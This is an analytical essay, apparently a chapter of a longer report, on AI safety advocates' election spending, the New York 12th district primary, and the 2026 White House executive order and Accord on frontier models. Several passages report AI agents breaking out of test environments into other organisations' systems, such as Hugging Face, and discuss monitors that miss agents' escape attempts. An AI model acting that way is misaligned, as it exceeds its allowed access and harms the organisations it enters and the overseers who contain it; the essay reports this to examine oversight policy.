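Spending totals for these groups vary by source. Gage used Transformer's tracker of federal filings, which on 6 November showed $27.9m from the industry side and $44.4m from safety and populist groups together. On Election Day, White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79m from AI groups, with $50.2m of it helping Democrats. A Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried after the election gave much larger figures: at least $54m for Leading the Future and, by its own count, more than $63m for Public First. Federal filings list spending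 for or against named federal candidates. The larger totals probably also cover issue advertising, state races and running costs, so the two sides should be compared using figures from one source.

None of this spending was large by the year's standards. The Straits Times' *US midterms* put Elon Musk's spending at more than $445m. The Republican Senate Leadership Fund spent over $558m and lost its five biggest races.

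### The case for Alex Bores

The AI groups spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district than on any other race. Alex Bores, a state legislator with a master's degree in computer science, entered the primary on 20 October 2025. He had made AI safety his priority after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and had pushed the RAISE Act through the legislature while technology companies lobbied against it. The district is in Manhattan and reliably Democratic, so the primary would decide who went to Congress.

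To make the case for donating, supporters in the AI safety movement estimated how much electing Bores would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. They guessed that the risk would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the American government handled AI wisely or badly. They attributed a tenth of that difference to Congress and thought Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. They then doubled the result because he might later become a senator or cabinet secretary. Multiplying 5% by 10%, 2% and 2 gives a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,000.

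They gave him a 20% chance of winning and estimated that $85,000 donated on his first day would raise that chance by one percentage point. Early money is worth more because a large first-day total attracts press coverage and endorsements. They thought a dollar given in 2026 would do only 40% as much. Any American citizen or permanent resident could give the campaign up to $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. They also warned that donations are public and could lose a donor a job in the Trump administration.

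Every input to the 1-in-5,000 figure is a guess, as its proponents said. The 2% is probably the least certain, because it depends on who would win if Bores didn't. Micah Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. If Lasher does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have, the benefit of electing Bores falls to 1 in 10,000. A donation to a primary in a safe seat affects which member of the same party wins, so it achieves less when the other candidates are better on AI safety.

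### The attack and the rescue

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was well behind the leaders in a crowded field. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, though he says he left over that work. Bores told reporters that the AI industry was terrified of him, and he used the attack to raise money.

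Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the industry got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supported Bores, and candidates often rise from single digits once voters start paying attention. But according to Encode AI, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, didn't think it was crazy to say the industry should have backed Bores instead.

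Public First and its allies then spent money to support Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts safety groups' spending for him at $19m and Leading the Future's spending against him at $8m. Bloomberg's figure for Public First is $15m, and totals from federal filings in HR NEWS (2026) give $13.2m. The differences probably come from separate groups such as You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

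Lasher won on 23 June with 39% to Bores's 35%. The governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed Lasher, and Bloomberg had spent about $10m supporting him. In his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Supporters of Bores estimated how much the first donations to his campaign would raise his chances of winning, and those estimates couldn't have held for anything like the $15m spent in 2026. Applied to that sum, they imply a gain of about 70 points, enough to make him a near-certain winner. Money given directly to a candidate also buys more advertising, because federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election.

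The opposition's spending matters more. Leading the Future spent $8m and Bloomberg $10m, for a total of $18m, roughly what the safety groups spent for Bores. The two sides' spending largely cancelled out, and the early favourite won.

### What the race did to donors

Leading the Future had beaten its first target, Bores, but seemed embarrassed by the win. Its election-night statement did not name him. OpenAI staff objected strongly to the involvement of their president, Brockman, and in September he backed out of a second $25m donation. He said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

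Both networks then largely avoided contested general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had put $50.7m into primaries, including $21.3m into the Bores race, and that by late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Public First had spent $1.1m on general elections by 26 October, and Leading the Future had spent $7.4m while holding $34m in cash.

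Public First's defenders say it had to fight. They argue that if Bores had lost to $8m of unanswered spending, every legislator thinking of writing a safety bill would have noticed, and Leading the Future would have acquired Fairshake's reputation for ending careers. In their view, the $15m was useful even though Bores lost. The industry's caution after June fits this argument, although the growing anger over data centers would also explain it.

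### Whether to concentrate the money

Leicht, by contrast, thinks that when a few similar groups spend heavily in a few visible places, they become easy to attack, even for opponents who spend less. The two networks also compete over whose money looks more frightening, so an endorsement from one gives the other a reason to join the same race. Candidates who see this decide to say nothing about AI. He reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members to avoid taking a position, and that many early donors felt they had mainly enriched campaign consultants.

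Spreading the money over many groups would keep attack advertisements from using any single one to stand for "AI safety". He also favours it as a way of working with different allies. These groups need time to build some history in Washington, hire respected senior staff and test their messages, so he wants donors who expect to become rich when the labs go public to announce now what they would fund.

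Leicht also gives the case against his own view. Democrats will probably drive AI regulation, and no Democrat can win by defying unions, parents' groups and public opinion all at once, so a donor might do best to back one well-run super PAC with one strategy. He replies that a group needs a certain amount of money to persuade politicians to care about AI safety and to develop a message that works for them, but that extra millions go into ordinary election fights, where they achieve little.

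The order of events in New York doesn't quite fit his account. Leading the Future attacked Bores before Public First had spent anything on him, so the industry's spending prompted the safety groups' spending, not the other way around. Spreading donations over twenty groups wouldn't have stopped the industry from choosing someone to attack. It might have kept the response from becoming a $15m contest, while leaving Bores with much less help against the attack.

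Suppose a network has $15m, the first $1m it spends in any race raises a candidate's chance of winning by three percentage points, and each doubling after that adds three more. Spending everything on one race would add about 15 points. Spending $1m on each of 15 races would add 45 points in total, or nearly half a seat on average. The single race is the better choice only if its candidate is worth more than about three ordinary friendly members, or about six if a rival network's advertisements cancel half the gain there.

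Bores's supporters thought he was worth that much because he might have been the only member of Congress who put AI safety first. That is a respectable reason to concentrate money on one candidate, but Public First's cheaper races look better in hindsight. It spent $1.6m to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a close primary in North Carolina. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican who held Colorado's 8th district. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law. Larsen's group had spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary.

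### November's results

The networks' records look very different, and none of them can be taken at face value.

| Network | What it did | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed 48 candidates for Congress | 41 elected | Many were in safe seats |
| Public First | Backed 17 candidates for Congress | 10 elected | Democrats won and Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 candidates | All 6 lost | All were Republicans in a Democratic wave |
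| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 5 candidates in the general election | All 5 lost | Four were Republicans, and one was also on Tomorrow Together's list |

*The first two rows are Bloomberg's count, from the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were uncalled. The other two are from Gage.*

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. A spokesman for Fairshake claimed that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5m went to losing candidates.

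Leading the Future's 41 wins in 48 races should also be compared with the number it could expect without spending anything. A hypothetical group that backed 40 favourites, each with a 97% chance, and eight candidates in toss-up races would expect about 43 wins without spending, so 41 is not impressive for a group that prefers safe seats. Gage found that the network entered three competitive general elections, for the Senate in South Carolina and the House in Montana and North Carolina, and lost all three. It ended the cycle with more than $20m unspent.

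Its largest general-election spending backed Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Estimates range from $3.2m in federal filings to $4.8m in press reports, which count two committees. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* put Graham's share of the vote at 46.5%, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Large sums arrived only when the seat was already in danger. Super PACs often spend late on candidates in trouble, so those candidates' losses don't prove that the advertisements repelled voters.

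Public First's wins and losses mostly followed party lines. Among its Democrats, Rutinel won, as did Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and whose supporting committee received $3m from the network. Its losing Republicans included Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry's Leading the Future had supported in the primary. If Public First had backed only Democrats, its win rate would have been much better, but it would have had fewer Republican allies in Congress, where most bills will need some Republican votes in the Senate.

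Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, was one of the few winners among the Republicans Public First supported. The group spent $263,000 on his primary, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Fairshake spent about $13.5m against his opponent in the general election, so if Ricketts feels grateful to either group, it is probably to Fairshake.

The populists' perfect record is the most striking but probably the least informative for donors. Their 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the ten had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time. A clean sweep was more likely than that because a wave moves all the races together.

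Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from a safely Democratic part of Los Angeles, is the exception. He lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres, after Guardrails spent more than $1m against him and $300,000 for her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The wave can't explain that result, but Gomez had come close to losing to a fellow Democrat before, so the money probably doesn't explain all of it.

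### Working out what the money did in Ohio

The Ohio Senate race is a useful test because the crypto industry spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in both 2024 and 2026. In 2026 he ran against Husted for JD Vance's old seat, and crypto groups spent $64m to stop him, about ten times Tomorrow Together's entire budget. With 97.3% of votes counted, Brown led Husted 49.7% to 45.5%, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026).

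To judge the spending, a donor needs to estimate what would have happened without it. One simple estimate adds the national swing to Brown's own 2024 result. Another starts from how much more Republican Ohio is than the country. Both need the national margin, so suppose again that Democrats won the House vote by 10 points.

| Democratic lead, in percentage points | Starting from Brown's 2024 result | Starting from Ohio's usual vote |
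|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −3.8 | −9.7 |
| National adjustment | +12.6 | +10.0 |
| Expected result in 2026 | +8.8 | +0.3 |
| Actual result in 2026 | +4.2 | +4.2 |
| Difference | −4.6 | +3.9 |

*Republicans won the national House vote by 2.6 points in 2024, so a 10-point Democratic lead is a swing of 12.6. Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points and the country by 1.5, so Ohio leaned Republican by 9.7.*

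Neither estimate is strong evidence that Fairshake's money or the populists' campaign against Husted worked. On the first, Brown did about five points worse than expected, and Fairshake could say that its money helped but wasn't enough. But Brown was a sitting senator in 2024 and a challenger in 2026, and losing the advantages of office could account for most of the shortfall. On the second, he did about four points better than expected, and the populists could credit their campaign. But he had also run about seven points ahead of his party's presidential candidate in 2024, which is more than enough to account for the surplus.

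Both estimates also depend on the national margin. If Democrats won the House vote by only 6 points, Brown's shortfall on the first estimate would almost vanish and his surplus on the second would double. A campaign group that reports only one baseline has usually picked the one that favors its case.

By the same calculation, Fairshake's best-known success, the defeat of Sherrod Brown in 2024, may have owed little to its spending. Brown lost by 3.8 points in a state Trump carried by 11.2, so he would very likely have struggled without any crypto money against him. Politicians nonetheless spent two years fearing the group.

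### What advertising and donations do

Field experiments measure the effect of campaigning more reliably than election results do, because researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments with nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Most voters know by November which party they prefer, and one more leaflet or conversation doesn't change that.

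They found that persuasion did sometimes work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign made an effort to find the voters who would care. Working America, a union-backed group, ran early experiments to find persuadable voters, and in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls and instinct. Campaign contact also had larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label.

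Television advertising may work somewhat better. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied elections from 2000 to 2018. They tracked how results changed with advertising, and compared neighbouring places that saw different advertisements because they were in different television markets. Advertising affected results at every level, but much more in races for the House, Senate and state offices than for president. Voters know less about candidates for those lower offices, so an advertisement can tell them something new.

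These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of half a point would be too small for many field experiments to detect but could still decide a close House race. Together they favour spending early in primaries and lesser-known contests over trying to rescue a candidate late in a well-known race. Races for state attorney general look particularly neglected, though advertising works relatively well in them and attorneys general enforce laws like California's SB 53.

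The race in New York's 12th district was a primary, so by this reasoning money should have had more effect there than almost anywhere. It may have, since Bores went from obscurity to 35% of the vote. But both sides were spending to reach the same voters, and a Manhattan primary with a Kennedy grandson running did not stay a low-information race for long.

Donations can also buy access to officials. In a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. The experiment measured access rather than decisions, and it concerned ordinary contributors rather than super PACs. Still, meetings with senior officials are valuable to AI safety advocates, whose subject takes time to explain.

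Access helps the industry more than it helps advocates, because an industry that wants no new law needs only 41 senators to sustain a filibuster, while advocates need 60 to pass anything. After Leading the Future lost its competitive races, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The industry can therefore block new laws even if most of its election spending is wasted. Alex Jacquez, the former Biden adviser who had described a chilling effect earlier in the campaign, now thinks members will be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, public anger protected the movement more than its own spending did.

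### Warning signs for donors

Winning a seat helps donors only if the winner supports their policies. Leading the Future spent more than $2m on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida after coming out in favour of the state AI rules its funders oppose. Safety donors could be disappointed in the same way. If their spending is working, Foushee, Rutinel, Wiener and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, all backed by Public First, should have sponsored or cosponsored a bill on audits or incident reporting by the summer of 2027. If most of them haven't, the network will have bought goodwill but little legislative support.

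Donors should also ask how much of a group's money went to races where its candidate had less than, say, a 75% chance of winning, and what share of those races it won. A group that reports only its overall record probably has a reason to leave these figures out. Public First's figures would look good on the Democratic side and poor on the Republican side, so a donor who wants Republican votes should ask what the network plans to do differently before 2028.

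A third sign, which is harder for Public First to control, would be Democratic candidates promising to refuse help from anyone connected to an AI company. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money politically toxic, and voters may not distinguish Anthropic's money from Andreessen's. Lasher didn't. Such promises would be a success for the populists, but they would hurt the largest safety network, which depends on a lab for half of its nonprofit's funds. There would then be a stronger practical case for Leicht's advice to build groups with other sources of money. Those groups would have to exist before the presidential primaries, and most candidates will start looking for donors in 2027.

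## Making agreements with the executive branch

Even if AI safety advocates spend well on elections, Congress probably still couldn't override a veto. Some advocates think the president matters more than Congress anyway, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a president can quickly pressure all of them. These advocates try either to persuade Donald Trump or to influence who succeeds him in January 2029.

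### What a president can do without Congress

Several existing laws give a president leverage over AI companies. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of the advanced chips that AI needs, and agencies can refuse to buy from companies that reject their safety terms. Joe Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report test results. The same law lets a president sponsor agreements among competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits, which labs might need if they wanted to slow down together. Plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

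Presidents also negotiate with foreign governments, and don't always need Senate approval for the agreements they reach. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* appealed to Trump's pride in his deals and urged him to get an AI agreement from Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026.

Courts limit what a president can order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills in wartime because no law allowed it, and a president who ordered a lab to stop training would face the same challenge. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Seth Herd argues that a concerned president could "easily" slow development. That claim is too strong if the labs resist, but Herd also points out that the government reacted at once, "if capriciously", to claims about the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic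 model.

### The June order

Trump's main step on frontier models before the summer's accidents was an executive order of 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Earlier drafts included a request for 90 days of government access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order shortened this to 30 days.

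Most of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities against AI-assisted hacking. The part that matters to safety advocates gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The last clause prohibits using the review to create a mandatory licence.

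Officials can have the model for up to 30 days before partners get it. If partners then had it for two weeks before general release, officials could have up to 44 days with it in total, which is useful time for patching software.

The review has serious gaps as a way to prevent a catastrophe. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that resisted being shut down, would escape review if its hacking ability were mediocre. Officials who found something alarming could warn the developer but couldn't stop the release. The review also starts too late to catch problems during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before any developer would be offering the government its 30 days.

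Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. This probably doesn't cover a lab whose agents break out by accident, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access.

The agencies kept the finished framework confidential, which prompted the September letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Its 28 signers, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Demand Progress, accepted that national security might justify withholding some of the framework. But they argued that a standard known only to the biggest labs would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress couldn't sensibly write such rules into law without seeing them. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell how many models the government has reviewed or whether any developer has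 changed a model as a result.

### The Accord, clause by clause

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The title is confusing because Trump ordered agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Accord covers today's frontier models as well as systems that outperform people at everything.

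The Western Journal, a conservative site, quotes the accord's clauses in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The clauses had no dates for two months, until 3 December, when administration officials met the companies and the White House announced deadlines (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What each company is meant to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
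| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The controls apply during training, so on paper they cover the stage that the June review misses. The clause on hacking responds directly to the summer's accidents. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

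The weakest words in the Accord are "as intended". If a lab expects a monitor to catch 70% of an agent's attempts to leave a test environment, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended, though it misses the other 30%. The Great American AI Act would have had auditors judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but the Accord leaves that judgement to the lab. Former communications regulator Tom Wheeler writes that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

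Connor Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the committee that screens foreign investment. Such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin objected that the pact's signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that they use a firm "will" only for holding regular meetings. He is right about enforcement, but he slightly understates the strength of the wording, because the signers also wrote that their companies were committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law required them.

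The White House's AI safety pact doesn't require companies to publish audit results and carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Some organisations broken into over the summer never noticed, according to the same article. When the victim doesn't know, only the lab can report the accident, so keeping audits secret is a bigger problem than it would be in a field like aviation.

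Some reports credited the Accord with more than it contains. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, wrote that the companies had promised to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle during development. The published clause mentions only independent assessments. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a separate promise of embedded evaluators two weeks earlier. The signers also did not promise to slow down, though several had just called for a slowdown.

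Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Who would check

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a funder of Leading the Future. The four report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).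 Trump said the force would deal with public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, which gives safety groups grounds to ask for a meeting before the report appears.

None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's only specialised centre for testing frontier models. That centre is struggling. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the centre's budget at $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (Trahan's office had put it at $15m). In April its new director lost the job within days. The next one left after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It also stopped publishing its safety findings on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

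Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Other people told AP that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more of the prominence and money it needs.

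Both could happen at once, and the best available test is whether the centre publishes again. A centre that answers to the White House and publishes results the labs dislike would be more useful than an independent one that publishes nothing. Secret testing can still protect software, since a bank can act on a private warning, but it does much less to help a senator judge whether a lab's audits are honest.

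The auditors will have trouble too. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told AP there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. Testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. The labs can also restrict an outside evaluator's access or end the arrangement.

### How safety advocates reacted

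Few of the named reactions to the Accord were simply for or against it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought it added little to existing pledges and might give the companies some antitrust cover, but did not rule out a law (*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz was warmer, calling it a small amount of real progress in his newsletter, thezvi (*A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*).

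Others were scathing about the pledge. The safety advocate Jeff Ladish wrote that self-regulation wasn't working, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, called the pledge an agreement not to be regulated, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the similar pledges Biden obtained in 2023, told Sanger that his colleagues had known then that voluntary promises wouldn't be enough, so an executive order followed.

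These critics mostly thought the Accord was too weak, but they could still take part in the next round and think the labs were right to sign.

### The case for engagement

Agreements with the executive branch are attractive because they can be made quickly. Trump took 15 days to go from calling the danger a hoax to signing a document that endorses outside audits, while the Senate's talks on a joint bill were stalling.

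The change in Trump's position also surprised people who follow his officials. The officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, and those ties had threatened to rule out such audits, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Now a Republican senator who supports audits can point to the president's signature. After the signing, even House Speaker Mike Johnson said "a little oversight" through transparency and external auditing would be appropriate.

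Personal access seems to have helped. Trump hosted Amodei at a private dinner after the summit with China and soon called him "fantastic". Amodei also met John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, for about 20 minutes. Mowshowitz, who reported both meetings, expected the relationship with Trump to flip at least five times in the next year.

Trump probably acted partly because an election was five weeks away. Eastland noted that more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. But officials set the deadlines a month after the election, when they had less to gain from appearing active. This is the best evidence so far that the Accord was more than a campaign gesture.

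Supporters also hope that Congress will make the promises legally binding. The signers wrote that this "may make sense" over time, and Crowell & Moring found that the FRONTIER Act already includes many of the same principles. Biden's 2023 pledges are a mixed precedent, since they led within months to an executive order that Trump cancelled.

### The case against

A lab that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The White House can complain, but Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing," and complaining would mean admitting that his own agreement had failed. AP reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

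Companies were also the only outside groups represented at the lunch. Nearly two dozen technology executives attended, while public interest groups were promised consultation afterwards. Anthropic was the closest thing safety advocates had to a representative there, which won't reassure advocates who distrust the labs. Amodei's access belongs to Anthropic, which can use it for goals other than safety.

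The charge that the Accord provides political cover is more damaging, because such cover could do harm even if every company complied. Members of Congress who don't want to vote on audits can now say the industry already has them. Mowshowitz warned in the autumn that Republicans might try again to block state AI laws before the new Congress met, and a voluntary pact would be convenient to offer in exchange.

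The Accord's effect on Congress can matter more than its direct value. In the earlier example, a modest audit law was worth 3 points of safety and had a 25% chance of passing. Suppose the Accord on its own is worth 0.2 points; like the other figures here, this one is invented. If the Accord lets senators say the problem is in hand, and the law's chance falls to 15%, advocates lose 0.3 points and end up 0.1 points worse off overall. If Trump's signature makes it safer for four Republicans to vote yes, and the chance rises to 35%, advocates gain 0.3 points on top of the 0.2.

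Johnson's remark slightly supports the more hopeful version, and Sacks's reaction slightly supports the other. The vote that would settle the question hasn't happened. Advocates can improve their odds by consistently describing the Accord as the president's endorsement of audits that Congress should now require.

### What to look for by February

The deadlines make the Accord easier to judge than most voluntary pledges. Each of the six companies made five dated promises (a team, an auditor, an announced process, minimum standards and a board meeting). On 1 February, an advocacy group could publish how many of the 30 promises the companies had kept.

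The raw score will overstate the Accord's effect, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed. If the companies report that they have kept 27 of the 30 promises, but had already done 15 of those things by September, the Accord can account for at most 12. Changes at Google, Meta and xAI would be better evidence of its effect than changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already asking for audits.

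Oddly, the schedule requires companies to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. It sets no deadline for the first audit report, so a board committee could hold its first meeting without an audit to read. If the companies haven't set a deadline by the spring, they will be paying for external oversight that isn't happening.

An auditor publishing a finding that its client dislikes, or a lab delaying a model because of such a finding, would be a better sign. OpenAI announced in the week of the signing that it would hold back a model over safety concerns, so voluntary restraint does happen, but the company made that decision before the Accord could have influenced it. If the Super Intelligence Force's report proposes turning the four layers into law, engagement will have produced something that both parties can vote for. If it proposes overriding state laws and leaving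 the layers voluntary, the critics will have been right about political cover.

### Choosing the next president

Herd thinks advocates should put more effort into the 2028 primaries, when neither party will have a sitting president running. He expects nearly every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election, because voters already dislike it, so the choice between sincere and insincere candidates comes in the primaries. That leaves advocates 2027 to find sincere candidates or win others over, in either party.

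The standard objection is that AI safety is not a high priority for voters, and the earlier polling supports it. Herd answers that a modest rise in salience would be enough to change whom candidates hire. He also thinks people without firm opinions tend to come to believe what they say in public. A candidate who adopts the language of AI safety to win votes, and then hires advisers who believe in it, might come to share their concern as president without having planned to.

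One commenter on his post went through the favourites to win the presidency, giving their odds in the second half of 2026 on Kalshi, a prediction market.

| Possible candidate | Odds | The commenter's account of their record |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R) | 22% | Has read a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe but tends to dismiss safety concerns |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | 13% | Wants to halt data centers but doubts that the technology matters much |
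| Marco Rubio (R) | 13% | Has said almost nothing about AI and is a hawk on China |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | 11% | Warned of catastrophic instability in 2023 and wants DNA orders screened to stop AI-designed weapons |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | 9% | Vetoed California's stricter safety bill and signed a weaker one |

Nobody on the list clearly makes severe AI risk their top priority. The commenter thought markets put an outsider's chances below 20%, so persuading a favourite looks more practical than finding another candidate like Alex Bores. Vance's position may be less fixed than the table suggests, given his "Frankenstein" remark in September. Ocasio-Cortez's policy would slow AI more than anyone else's, but her reasons have little to do with losing control of AI, and she might trade the policy away for something she cares about more.

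Suppose a campaign raises by two points the chance that a party nominates someone who would act on AI safety. If it does this in both parties' primaries, the chance of a president who would act rises by two points, whichever party wins in November. If it does this in only one, the gain is about one point in an even race. Working in both primaries costs twice as much, so the gain per dollar is about the same, but it helps under either winner and doesn't make the cause look partisan.

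Timing is a harder problem, because the next president doesn't take office for 25 months. Herd cites forecasts that put much of the chance of very powerful AI in the 2029–33 term, which would make this plan well timed. For advocates who expect it sooner, the only president they can work with is Trump, even if they dislike the terms.

Herd also concedes that a president strong enough to control the labs could abuse that control, and replies that this makes it more important to elect someone trustworthy. Advocates can't count on that happening. Any power over AI that they persuade one president to claim will pass to the next, so they should prefer powers that come with published rules and a role for Congress. The 28 organisations asked Trump for roughly this in September.

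If Brad Carson is right that every Democratic contender will favour some kind of pause, supporting one will no longer distinguish them. It would be more useful to ask a candidate in 2027 which existing law they would use against a lab that ignored a failed audit, and who on their staff could explain how. Candidates who took the subject seriously before September 2026 deserve more trust than those who took it up later.

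## Working outside elections

Advocates can also pressure politicians already in office without backing any candidate. They can march, recruit members, brief lawmakers without donating to them, sue the labs or campaign on ballot measures. These methods avoid the hostility that attack advertisements create, but none has yet produced a federal law on frontier models.

### Protest and membership groups

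PauseAI, founded in 2023, is the best-known membership group. It has national branches and an open chat server. Stop the AI Race, a newer group, organises marches on the labs' offices.

In March 2026 Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause AI development if everyone else did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

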